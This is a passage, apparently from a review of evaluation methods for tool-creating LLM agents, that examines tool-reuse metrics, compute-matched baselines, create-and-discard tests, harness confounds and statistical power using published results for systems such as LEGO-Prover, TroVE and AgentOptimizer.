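The lemma that Llama 3.1 reused word for word states that *a*^(*mn*) = (*a*^*m*)^*n*, which is useful in many problems. The only lemma whose name appeared in three or more proofs defines *f*(*x*) as 5*x* + 4 and then proves that 5*x* + 4 = *f*(*x*), so a lemma can evidently be reused without being useful.

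LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas served as reference examples, so the absence of copies doesn't show that lemmas weren't reused. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested for soft reuse at every possible cut-off. For a cut-off τ, they counted a solved problem as showing soft use if any lemma in its prompt scored at least τ. They counted it as showing soft reuse if one of those lemmas also scored at least τ in the proof of another problem. They then plotted the share of solved problems in each group as τ rose from 0 to 1.

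The curves for soft use and soft reuse separated quickly. By a cut-off of 0.7, soft reuse was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When it reached zero, 30% to 40% of solved problems still showed soft use. The models clearly used the lemmas, but almost always used each one for only one problem.

These curves also show how much the retrieval step limited reuse. At a cut-off of 0, every lemma in a prompt counts as used, but the curve for soft reuse still started below 100%. This is because some problems received no lemma that any other problem received, so the model had no chance to reuse one. An evaluator can use this starting point to distinguish lemmas that are too specific from lemmas that the system never offered twice.

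Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also compared lemmas from the prompts with lemmas the system had written but never put into a prompt. At high cut-offs, lemmas from the prompts were more likely to match one proof, as expected if the model was reading them, but no more likely to match two. This is their most convincing test for soft reuse, because it shows how much apparent reuse arises from shared vocabulary alone.

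A model could still reuse a lemma's idea in different words. To check for this, they computed embeddings of the lemmas and proofs, as Xia and colleagues did with tool interfaces. Among the proofs each lemma was retrieved for, they compared its similarity to the closest proof with its similarity to the second closest. A lemma that helped with two problems should be similar to both proofs, but similarity dropped sharply from the closest proof to the second closest.

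This test is harder to interpret because the closest proof always scores at least as high as the second closest, so some drop would appear even in a library with plenty of reuse. The paper reports no comparison with lemmas that several proofs are known to share, so it is unclear how large a drop would rule out reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also argue that a heavily paraphrased lemma loses much of its value because Isabelle has verified only the original. When they ran Llama 3.1 without sharing lemmas between problems, it solved about as many problems as it did with sharing.

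These findings are limited, partly because all five models are well behind current ones. To save money, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 20% of miniF2F's test problems, and Qwen3-14B and o3-mini on 10%, or about 24 problems. o3-mini solved only about seven problems per run, so a lemma had little chance to appear twice. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are stronger evidence because they cover the whole test set, and the developers' own logs show the same pattern. Comparing lemmas with finished proofs can't show whether the lemmas helped LEGO-Prover's evolver write lemmas for other problems. The Llama 3.1 run without sharing tests that possibility, because it also blocked reuse across problems in the evolver.

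Low reuse may also be due to the benchmark. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues noted in 2024 that a system might be able to learn reusable tools but be tested on problems with too little in common. Finding no reuse on miniF2F is therefore weaker evidence of how LEGO-Prover would do on, for instance, a textbook chapter whose exercises all rest on a few theorems.

### TroVE and AgentOptimizer did reuse functions

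Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found plenty of direct reuse in the other two systems. On the table problems of TabMWP, TroVE with Code Llama made 80,640 attempts in import mode over three runs, and 7,546 of them were correct. The correct attempts used 25 library functions. `total_cost` was reused 2,716 times in one run, while `range_of_values` was reused five times in another. With Llama 3.1, 16,841 attempts were correct, and they used 30 functions.

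TroVE makes five import-mode attempts per question, and these figures appear to count programs, so one question can contribute up to five reuses of the same function. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call their count optimistic because they treat a question as solved if any import-mode attempt is correct, even if TroVE's vote would have selected a different answer.

Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show the effect of such choices. The 2024 study counted only three reuses in correct solutions. For the same system and model, the tables in the 2026 paper add up to 321 reuses over three runs, or about 107 per run. The libraries differ from run to run, but much of the increase probably comes from counting every correct import-mode attempt rather than only the answers that TroVE selected. Even by this broader count, no function was reused in algebra, geometry, intermediate algebra or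 precalculus.

AgentOptimizer makes its functions on training problems, so any correct test solution that calls one counts as a reuse. With GPT-4o, the agent got 154 of 240 geometry attempts right over three runs, and the reuse counts for individual functions add up to 44. In precalculus, they add up to 89 for 148 correct attempts. If no solution called more than one function, 29% of the correct geometry solutions and 60% of the correct precalculus solutions involved reuse.

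The most popular function in precalculus was `execute_math_code`, with 21 reuses in one run. Judging by its name, it may do little that the agent's Python interpreter couldn't already do. Many of TroVE's functions are simple too. Both systems reused functions, but with equal budgets neither consistently beat a model without a library.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Once evaluators have counted the reuses, they still have to summarize them. In the invented spreadsheet example, seven of the 12 functions are never reused, three are reused once each, and two are reused 12 and 9 times. Each of these 24 reuses occurs in a different question, and all 24 questions are among the 48 that the agent answers correctly. The table shows three common summaries, along with what happens if the agent deletes the seven functions before anyone counts:

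| Measure | All 12 functions counted | Seven functions deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses per tool | 24/12 = 2.0 | 24/5 = 4.8 |
| Share of tools reused | 5/12 = 42% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Share of solved questions with a reuse | 24/48 = 50% | 24/48 = 50% |

The average of 2.0 describes none of the functions well, because two of them account for 21 of the 24 reuses. The share of tools treats a function with one reuse the same as a function with 12. Both measures rise when the agent deletes functions it never reused, even though it reuses tools no more than before. Such deletions don't affect the share of solved questions, which is the most relevant of the three to a claim about accuracy because it sets an upper limit on how many correct answers reuse could have produced.

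Published results show that these measures can rank the same systems differently. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a directory that persisted between tasks and encouraged them to write reusable tools. The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks of office work: TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

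| Benchmark | Model | Tools created | Used in a later task | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| APEX-Agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

On APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 produced more tools that it went on to use, but GPT-5.5 used a larger share of what it made. Which benchmark comes out ahead also depends on the measure. With both models combined, the agents used 57% of their tools again on APEX-Agents and 55% on TheAgentCompany. But they called a created tool in 58% of APEX-Agents tasks and 66% of TheAgentCompany tasks. (The task figures include first uses.)

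These results also suggest that, although LEGO-Prover almost never reused its tools, current models do when they work on related tasks and are told to reuse them. However, Mak and colleagues counted uses in failed tasks too, and they found no detectable gain in score from the saved tools.

*VESTA* (2026), which describes an agent that writes functions to explore data, contains a complete reversal. It reports two measures for three sets of problems:

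| Problems | Tools created | Share of tools reused | Average calls per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 148 | 85.1% | 1.75 |
| Easy | 82 | 78.0% | 1.93 |
| Astronomy | 73 | 69.9% | 2.07 |

The set with the highest share of reused tools has the fewest calls per tool, and the set with the lowest share has the most. An agent that calls most of its tools twice gets a high share but a modest average, while one that calls a few tools many times and rarely reuses the rest gets a low share and a high average. All of this reuse is within single problems, so it doesn't show that any tool helped with a second problem.

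Percentages can also differ because they have different denominators. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) reports a reuse rate of 91.6% (263 of 287) for a system that assembles robotics benchmarks from a shared set of 64 distinct skills. Each skill is counted once for every benchmark it serves, so a skill that serves seven benchmarks is counted seven times. If the other 24 cases are skills that each serve a single benchmark, at most 40 of the 64 skills, or 63%, were reused.

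A reuse rate needs a baseline, even when its denominator is sensible. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that coding agents chose a tool they had already used in 79.1% of cases. This is weak evidence about their habits, because an agent with only a few tools soon has to repeat one. Shuffling the order of the steps only slightly reduced how often the same tool appeared twice in a row. For saved tools, an evaluator can get a similar baseline from the test that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used, by checking how often tools the model never saw seem to reappear in its solutions.

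### How SciEvo counts reuse

SciEvo is one of the few benchmarks of tool creation that reports reuse alongside accuracy. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, assembled 1,590 problems in physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science. Their own system, TTE-Zero, starts with an empty library and breaks each problem into steps. For each step it retrieves a saved function or, if none fits, writes a new one. They define a tool reuse rate as

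TRR@*k* = |{*t* ∈ *T* : *h*(*t*) ≥ *k*}| / |*T*|,

where *T* is the library and *h*(*t*) is the number of times that tool *t* was used. In words, it is the share of tools with at least *k* uses. These are the rates on SciEvo, mainly with the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| System | TRR@1 | TRR@2 | TRR@5 | TRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTE-Zero | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| CheMatAgent | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
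| KTCE | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CREATOR | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Despite its name, TRR@1 doesn't measure reuse, because a tool that solves one problem and is never used again still counts in full. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe their TRR@1 of 0.99 as showing that the system reused almost every tool. TRR@2 comes closest to measuring the share of tools reused at least once. If each of the invented agent's functions also helped with the question it was written for, the agent would have a TRR@1 of 100%, a TRR@2 of 42% and a TRR@10 of 17%.

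Reporting several values of *k* is better than reporting a single percentage because it shows whether reuse is widespread or limited to a few tools. It can also change how two systems compare. On SciEval, an older set of science questions, TTE-Zero had a higher TRR@2 than CheMatAgent (0.35 versus 0.16), but both had a TRR@10 of 0.05.

The high rates on SciEvo should be treated with some caution. TTE-Zero deletes rarely used tools once its library exceeds 500, which raises the rate if Lu and colleagues calculated it from the tools that remained. They also don't say exactly what increases a tool's count. In their published algorithm, every tool starts with a count of one, which would make TRR@1 equal to 1 in every test, but they report values as low as 0.48. The formula also doesn't require the final answer to be correct, and TTE-Zero answered only 62% of SciEvo's problems correctly.

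The comparison with CREATOR is also uneven, because CREATOR isn't designed to keep tools for later problems. Lu and colleagues used TTE-Zero to build the library of 925 functions that accompanies the benchmark, so the problems may suit TTE-Zero's way of dividing up work. On SciBench, which other researchers made, TTE-Zero's TRR@2 was lower, at 0.71, but still far higher than the other systems' scores.

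The same approach had much lower reuse rates in a second experiment. Lu and colleagues started the system with a library for materials science and had it solve chemistry problems, adding new tools as it went. Only 24% of the new tools were used at least once, and 11% at least twice. For physics problems, the figures were 32% and 16%. They treat a low rate for the original materials science tools as a good sign, because it suggests that the system avoided functions from the wrong field. A low reuse rate can mean that an agent wrote unnecessary tools or that it was right not to use tools that didn't suit the tasks, and an evaluator has to look at the tasks to know which.

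## Finding out what caused a gain in accuracy

An agent can reuse its saved tools often without being more accurate because of them, since it might have solved the same tasks by writing fresh code each time. To find out what caused a gain, an evaluator removes one possible cause at a time and checks how much of the gain is left. Tool-creating agents need three controls:

- An equal-compute baseline gives the plain model the same budget as the agent. It shows how much of the gain extra computation can explain.
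- A create-and-discard test lets the agent write tools but deletes them after each task. It shows how much the agent gains from keeping them.
- A harness-matched baseline runs the plain model in the agent's own harness. It shows how much comes from the surrounding program and its prompts.

In the invented spreadsheet example, the evaluator runs the first two:

| Version | Questions right |
|---|---|
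| Plain model, asked once | 42 of 60 |
| Plain model with as many tokens as the agent | 47 of 60 |
| Agent that discards its tools after each question | 47 of 60 |
| Full agent | 48 of 60 |

The agent answers six more questions correctly than the plain model, but only one more when the plain model gets the same number of tokens. Deleting the agent's tools also lowers its score by only a net one question, although 24 of its correct answers reused a saved function.

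### Matching the budget

Developers usually match systems by attempts or steps, but a step can take far more compute in one system than in another. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2026) found that one attempt by LEGO-Prover, including the evolver's work, took 6 to 14 times as much compute as one by the baseline, Draft, Sketch and Prove.

A better measure is a weighted sum of tokens:

cost = *a* × input tokens + *b* × output tokens.

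For commercial models, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues set *a* and *b* to the provider's prices. For open models, which have no single price, they weighted input and output tokens equally. The choice of weights can matter because a tool library mostly adds input tokens, whereas extra attempts also add output tokens.

On part of TabMWP, for example, TroVE used about 17,500 tokens per problem, and the plain model with 15 candidates used about 15,200, or 87% as many. The plain model used 77% as many input tokens but 106% as many output tokens. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the plain model would have cost about 97% as much as TroVE.

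Tokens also don't determine how long a system takes. Sesterhenn and colleagues gave TroVE and the plain model 15 calls each per problem on the same type of graphics card. The plain model finished the MATH problems in 84 hours and TroVE in 148, probably because the plain model could produce all 15 candidates in one batch. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of tool and skill evaluations, points out that calls, tokens and elapsed time are different resources. An evaluator should give each system the same amount of the resource that the developers' claim is about and report how much of the others each system used.

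If the claim is about a fixed set of tasks, the comparison should include the cost of building the library. If the developers expect to use the library for much longer, the evaluator can report the building cost and the cost per task separately, so readers can work out the total for their own workload.

An evaluator can equalize the budgets by cutting the tool-making system's budget or raising the baseline's. Raising the baseline's is fairer to a system whose library needs time to grow, but it costs more to run.

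### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues first cut LEGO-Prover's attempts until it cost about as much as the baseline. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the baseline LEGO-Prover's routines for correcting proofs. These are the shares of miniF2F test problems that each version proved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Test problems used | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, as many attempts | LEGO-Prover, about the same cost |
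|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

In the original comparison, LEGO-Prover cost about $125 per run and the baseline cost $23. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover's lead fell from 6.2 points to 0.7, about a third of one problem in a sample of 49. With o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, it did worse than the baseline.

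The GPT-4o-mini result is harder to interpret. The baseline was ahead even before the correction, so the result can't show that compute caused LEGO-Prover's original lead. To check whether their prompts had put LEGO-Prover at a disadvantage, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tried five paraphrases, but none helped.

With fewer attempts, LEGO-Prover might also have stopped before its library became useful. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore let the baseline make more attempts until it cost about as much as the full system. The baseline then generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout the run. The researchers couldn't afford to complete this test with o3-mini, so the evidence for that model comes only from the shortened runs.

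Llama 3.1 was the exception. Extra attempts closed more than half of the gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead. A separate experiment, in which LEGO-Prover couldn't share lemmas between problems, showed that the library didn't account for the rest of the lead. Without that experiment, an evaluator might have credited the library with it.

### AgentOptimizer without a gain to explain

Zhang and colleagues had argued that AgentOptimizer's repeated training produces functions that improve performance, whereas one-off tool creation only ensures that functions run. With GPT-4, they reported that accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.8% in geometry and from 53.8% to 62.5% in precalculus. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, the trained functions didn't improve accuracy in any branch of MATH they tested:

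| Model and branch | Accuracy with functions | Accuracy without | Training cost | Answering cost with functions | Answering cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, geometry | 64.2% | 66.3% | $9.70 | $1.52 | $1.28 |
| GPT-4o, precalculus | 61.7% | 63.3% | $8.73 | $2.20 | $1.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, geometry | 60.0% | 60.0% | $0.64 | $0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini, precalculus | 58.8% | 58.8% | $0.65 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
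| GPT-4o-mini, algebra | 85.8% | 88.3% | $0.31 | $0.13 | $0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini, counting | 79.2% | 83.8% | $0.36 | $0.12 | $0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, number theory | 75.4% | 79.6% | $0.37 | $0.10 | $0.07 |

The baseline matched or beat AgentOptimizer with a smaller budget, so it did not need a larger one. Even excluding the cost of training, answering with GPT-4o cost about 18% more with the functions, because the prompt had to include their descriptions.

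This doesn't prove that the original gain was due to chance. Zhang and colleagues hadn't released their random selection of questions, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues drew new sets of 20 training and 80 test questions. The functions may also have been less useful to the newer models. Many of the functions just chained two commands from SymPy, a Python package for algebra, and the baseline agent could use Python too. Still, chance is a plausible explanation, because the original gains amounted to only four questions in geometry and seven in precalculus.

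### TroVE and the gains that remained

The TroVE results cover two models and ten sets of questions: the seven branches of MATH and three collections of questions about tables (TabMWP, WTQ and HiTab). The number after each system is how many candidate answers it drew per question:

| Questions | Code Llama: plain, 5 | TroVE, 15 | Plain, 15 | Llama 3.1: plain, 5 | TroVE, 15 | Plain, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
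| Algebra | 21.8% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |
| Counting | 21.2% | 26.9% | 23.6% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Geometry | 7.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Intermediate algebra | 11.6% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Number theory | 25.9% | 29.6% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Prealgebra | 29.1% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 43.2% | 40.8% | 49.0% |
| Precalculus | 12.3% | 20.4% | 15.4% | 15.8% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
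| TabMWP | 44.3% | 40.1% | 45.4% | 64.2% | 57.2% | 64.1% |
| WTQ | 20.0% | 14.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| HiTab | 14.8% | 16.2% | 17.1% | 19.5% | 22.3% | 23.5% |

With Llama 3.1, the plain model with 15 candidates beat TroVE on everything except precalculus, where the difference was within the variation between runs. With Code Llama, TroVE stayed ahead in algebra, counting, number theory and precalculus, by 1.6 to 5.0 points.

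The 2025 re-evaluation by Sesterhenn and colleagues shows the same pattern, but it isn't an independent confirmation. The 2026 paper describes it as a preliminary version of its TroVE results, and their Code Llama scores on MATH agree to within rounding. The 2025 paper adds results for a range of budgets:

| Candidates per question | Plain model | TroVE, after the voting repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | – |
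| 3 | 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 21% | 22% |
| 9 | 23% | 24% |
| 15 | 24% | 25% |

TroVE's developers reported 12% for the plain model on MATH, close to its score with a single candidate. Sesterhenn and colleagues conclude that the original baseline probably had one candidate, compared with TroVE's 15. On TabMWP, though, the original baseline of 43% is closer to what Sesterhenn and colleagues got with five candidates (42%) than with one (36%), so the developers may not have used the same number of candidates on every benchmark.

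Direct reuse can't explain why TroVE stayed ahead with Code Llama in algebra and precalculus, because no correct answer there used a saved function. TroVE may have stayed ahead because its three prompts lead the model to try different approaches. With five candidates per mode, create mode correctly answered 8% of the MATH problems that neither of the other modes solved. If this explanation is right, the model benefits from writing a function for the current problem, as CREATOR's results also suggested.

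Another possible explanation for the precalculus result is that TroVE saves import statements, which load existing Python packages, as well as functions. Import mode did better than skip mode in precalculus even though the libraries contained almost no functions for it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested in 2024 that saved import statements might help slightly in some subjects. That would be a benefit of keeping a library, but a developer could get the same benefit by adding a line to the plain model's prompt.

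A larger budget also helps the plain model only if the model can use it well. With 15 candidates, the plain model had at least one correct candidate for 43% of MATH problems, but the vote chose a correct answer for only 24%. For TroVE, the figures were 44% and 25%. On WTQ, the plain model did slightly worse with 15 candidates than with five. An evaluator could try other ways for the plain model to use its budget, such as checking and repairing its answers, and choose among them on separate tasks.

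### Deleting the tools

An equal-compute baseline differs from a tool-making agent in many ways, so it can't show which part of the agent caused a remaining gain. To test the library specifically, the evaluator runs the same agent with the same prompts and limits but deletes each tool at the end of the task it was made for. The agent can still call a tool any number of times within that task. For a system that makes its tools in advance, such as LATM, the equivalent is to have the model write a new function for each question.

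Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether sharing lemmas between problems explained LEGO-Prover's remaining lead with Llama 3.1. They gave each problem its own database, so the system could write lemmas and improve them over many attempts at one problem but couldn't reuse them on another. LEGO-Prover proved 30.9% of the full test set without sharing and 29.0% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Its lead over the baseline therefore doesn't depend on a shared library. The researchers suspect that Llama 3.1 is better at improving an existing proof than at writing one from scratch, but they haven't tested this.

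The 2024 version of the experiment was much weaker. It used GPT-4o-mini on only 12 problems, and the system solved one fewer problem without sharing. Even a good library has little chance to be useful across 12 problems.

In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed import mode from TroVE and split the 15 candidates into eight from skip mode and seven from create mode. Besides the gain in number theory, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.0% in counting and from 12.0% to 13.4% in intermediate algebra, but fell from 5.8% to 5.0% in geometry. Only the gains in number theory and counting were statistically significant.

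These results suggest that the library didn't help enough to justify the candidates TroVE used on it. But Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the test before anyone had reported the fault in TroVE's voting. TroVE chose one answer from each mode by vote, then voted again among those answers. The version without a library had two modes instead of three, so each first vote had more candidates. That may have helped this version, so the apparent harm from the library could partly be an effect of the voting.

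*Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools* (Suppa and Kopčan, 2026) reports the broadest test of keeping tools. It covered four models on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks, and on the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 customer-service tasks. It also varied how the agent found its saved tools, including embedding search and a search that accounted for dependencies between tools. Varying the retrieval method matters because a single weak one could make a good library look useless.

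They report ten comparisons between keeping tools and discarding them. Keeping tools had a median effect of +0.4 points and a mean effect of −0.4, with a range from −9.5 to +6.0. None of the paired significance tests they report was significant, and the lowest *p*-value was 0.09. On BigCodeBench-Hard, all eight versions they compared, some with saved tools and some without, scored within 2 points of each other.

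Keeping tools can be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because an agent that discards them has to use tokens to write them again. SkillCraft reported large token savings with little change in the number of tasks solved. An evaluator should therefore compare the two versions' token use as well as their accuracy.

Deleting a library also shortens the prompt, which can itself raise or lower accuracy. *SkillCenter* (2026) controls for this by giving four models either three skills retrieved from a large library or a placebo of three irrelevant skills of similar length. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones or than no skills at all. A skill the researchers knew to be necessary did help, but only when the model lacked the knowledge in it. The library's skills came from outside sources rather than from the agent's own work, but the same placebo would work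 for created tools.

*SkillRL* (2026) appears to contradict these findings, because performance fell by up to 25% when its developers replaced the skill library with raw records of earlier attempts. But this test compared two ways of keeping experience, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform without any stored experience. The agent also learned to use its skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues studied systems that rely on prompting alone, and they suggest such training as one way to make libraries work.

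### Matching the harness

Tool-making agents often have a better harness than the plain model they're compared with. The harness may let the model take more steps, show it error messages or remind it to check its work. These features could raise the plain model's accuracy too, so a fair baseline should have all of them and lack only the ability to create tools.

Suppa and Kopčan measured this on the airline tasks. An agent that created tools and discarded them scored 18 points higher than the model used directly. They then added the differences between the two versions one at a time:

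| What they added | Gain | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | +10 points | 5 of 50 |
| An instruction to use the available tools | +6 points | 3 of 50 |
| The steps for creating tools | +2 points | 1 of 50 |

Sixteen of the 18 points gained in accuracy came from changes that don't involve creating a tool. Suppa and Kopčan conclude that tool creation mainly encourages agents to use the capabilities they already have. On these tasks, a developer could get most of the gain by running the plain model in the agent's harness and telling it to use the available tools.

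The exact split may depend on the order of the changes. For example, the instruction might have added more or less than 6 points without the new harness. Running every combination would show this, but three changes would then require eight versions instead of four.

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the loss from changing the prompt's format, the overhead of the tool-calling procedure and the benefit of running the tool, but for agents with ordinary tools. When problems contained distracting information, models with tools didn't necessarily do better than models that reasoned in words. The harness can therefore hide a benefit from tools as well as create the appearance of one.

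The effects of a harness are especially hard to separate from those of the model when each model runs in a different harness. *The Regression Tax* (2026) pairs each harness with the model it normally uses, and acknowledges that it can't tell the two effects apart. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) avoids the problem by running every model in each of four harnesses, with different sets of skills and with or without memory. It has only four tasks so far, so its design is more useful than its results.

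### How small an effect these tests can detect

Suppa and Kopčan's estimate of 2 points for the tool-creation steps corresponds to one task out of 50. An effect that small could easily be due to chance, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

When two versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't provide evidence of a difference. The exact McNemar test, which *SkillCenter* uses, treats each of these tasks as a coin toss. If the new version wins all *w* of them, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is

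*p* = 2 × (1/2)^*w*.

With no losses, the *p*-value is 0.063 for five wins and 0.031 for six. If the new version also loses some tasks, it needs a larger net gain to reach the same *p*-value. With one attempt per task, a net gain of fewer than six tasks therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level. Six tasks are 12 points on a 50-task benchmark and about 4 points on a 148-task one. In a single run of the airline tasks, none of the three gains in the table would be significant separately, though the total of 18 points might be.

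A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that keeping tools has no effect either. Suppose the versions with and without saved tools disagree on a fifth of the tasks. The 95% margin of error is then about 12 points with 50 tasks and 7 points with 148. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect δ is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × *q* / δ²,

where *q* is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. With *q* = 0.2, an evaluator would need about 630 tasks to detect an effect of 5 points and about 3,900 to detect one of 2 points. Running each task several times reduces the noise, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other tasks.

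Suppa and Kopčan's ten comparisons are more informative together than any one alone, although they aren't independent, because many use the same tasks. Their median is near zero, so keeping tools is unlikely to give a large, consistent benefit on these benchmarks, but it could still give a benefit of 2 or 3 points.

Small samples are hard to avoid when tasks are expensive. *LH-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of removing expert-written instructions from agents that turn designs into code, using seven pairs of runs across three harnesses. *LH-Bench* calls this test underpowered and treats the results only as an indication of the effect's direction. The same caution applies to the invented example, where the library's apparent contribution is one question out of 60.

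### When keeping tools has a chance to help

One reasonable objection developers can make to these negative results is that charging the whole cost of a library to a short test is unfair, because the library may later serve thousands of tasks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* notes that LATM's cost calculation explicitly spreads the cost of making a tool over later questions. The paper also warns against the reverse mistake of using results from a mature library to predict the cost of building a new one for a small job.

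Spreading the training cost over more tasks only helps if the library saves money on each task or improves the results. In the re-test of AgentOptimizer with GPT-4o, a geometry question cost about 1.9 cents with the functions and 1.6 cents without them, and accuracy was no higher with them, so answering more questions would not have recovered the $9.70 spent on training. LEGO-Prover and TroVE might in principle have improved with a longer run, but LEGO-Prover generally did not pull ahead as its library grew, and TroVE's lead over the plain model stayed at about one point as the budget rose.

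The other objection is that keeping tools can't improve an agent's score on a benchmark whose tasks have little in common. This is a serious limitation of the results on MATH, miniF2F and probably BigCodeBench-Hard. Airline customers keep making similar requests, so the airline tasks seem a better test, but there are only 50 of them.

Conditions can be quite different in real use. Kujanpää and colleagues describe production agents that follow standard operating procedures and write new code for the same steps on every request. Their system instead builds and checks its tools before deployment. Here, the create-and-discard version would repeat the same work each time, so keeping the tools should at least save time.

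*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found a small benefit from saving lessons in another repetitive setting. Its agents repeatedly revise machine-learning programs and code for graphics processors. They performed 2.1% better on average with lessons saved from earlier rounds than without them. Lessons aren't functions, but the result suggests that saving material from earlier attempts can help when an agent returns to the same problem.

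Before concluding that an agent's library is useless, an evaluator can check whether any library would help on the chosen tasks, for example by giving the agent good tools written by people. SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark that *SkillBuffBench* describes, did this with curated skills on 87 tasks. The curated skills raised the average score by 16.6 points, although scores fell on 13 tasks, and skills that the model wrote itself did not provide the same benefit. If human-written tools help and created tools don't, the problem is probably the created tools or the way the agent retrieves them. If neither helps, the tasks may be unsuitable for testing a library.

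Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend building artificial tasks from a known library for the same purpose. The evaluator would know which functions the tasks share, so a create-and-discard test on these tasks could show whether an agent fails to benefit from its tools even when reuse is clearly possible.

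## Judging the tool library as a whole

A tool that works well by itself can make an agent worse when added to a library. It may duplicate another tool, make the right tool harder to find, or lead the agent to abandon a method that worked. An evaluator who tests tools one at a time won't see these problems, because they depend on what else the library contains.

### What goes wrong as tools accumulate

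Finding the right tool gets harder as a library grows. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which the agent selected the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills. Accuracy fell to 92% with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The drop depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how similar the skills are, so these sizes aren't general limits. An evaluator can measure the effect for a particular agent by adding tools that none of the tasks need, while keeping the tasks and the tools they do need the same.

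Retrieving the wrong tools can lower accuracy as well as waste tokens. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a system called LYRA succeeded 93% of the time with retrieved skills and examples but only 66% of the time with randomly chosen ones. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that even a highly ranked skill often added cost without changing whether the answer was correct.

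Duplicates make it harder to retrieve tools and to judge which ones are useful. If an agent has used the same function five times under each of two names, each copy's record shows only five of the ten uses. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore admits a new skill only if it differs enough from every active skill and from every skill the system has removed as harmful. Lu and colleagues reject a new tool if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of an existing tool exceeds 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

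Such filters can reject a tool the agent needs, such as `total_for_year` when the library already holds `total_for_month`. A better measure of redundancy is the share of tools that return the same outputs as another tool when both are run on the same set of inputs. That set needs to include unusual inputs, or two functions that differ only in how they handle a blank cell will look identical.

Libraries also accumulate unneeded tools. In one run in *SkillFlow* (2026), the system created about 63 skills and ended with 11. The library twice grew to around 20 skills before the system pruned it, removing 14 the first time and 8 the second. The paper takes this as evidence that creating many skills and then pruning them works better than only adding them. A record of library size can't establish that without a comparison run that keeps every skill.

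*Selm* (2026) gives accuracy at each stage. A small Qwen model started with five spreadsheet skills and scored 17.5% on the questions used to select skills. Adding five more left the score unchanged. In the next round, the system added two skills and lowered the ranking of four existing ones, and the score rose to 30.0%. Because the system made both changes in the same round, the result doesn't show which change helped.

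An evaluator can test whether an old tool is still needed by switching it off. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes a rule from a system called SLIM, which treats the model as having nearly learned to do a skill unaided if it succeeds at least 60% of the time with the skill and keeps at least 85% of that success without it. The paper warns that rules based on success rates can fail if the judge accepts wrong answers, because a harmful skill then appears to succeed.

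The most damaging problem is regression, in which a change to the library breaks something the agent could do before. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that a library can produce a net gain and still cause failures on tasks the agent would complete without it. Total accuracy doesn't show these losses. Suppose the invented spreadsheet agent answers 16 of 20 questions correctly when its library has six functions, and 17 when it has all 12. It might have gained three questions and lost two, in which case its regression rate would be 2/16, or 12.5%.

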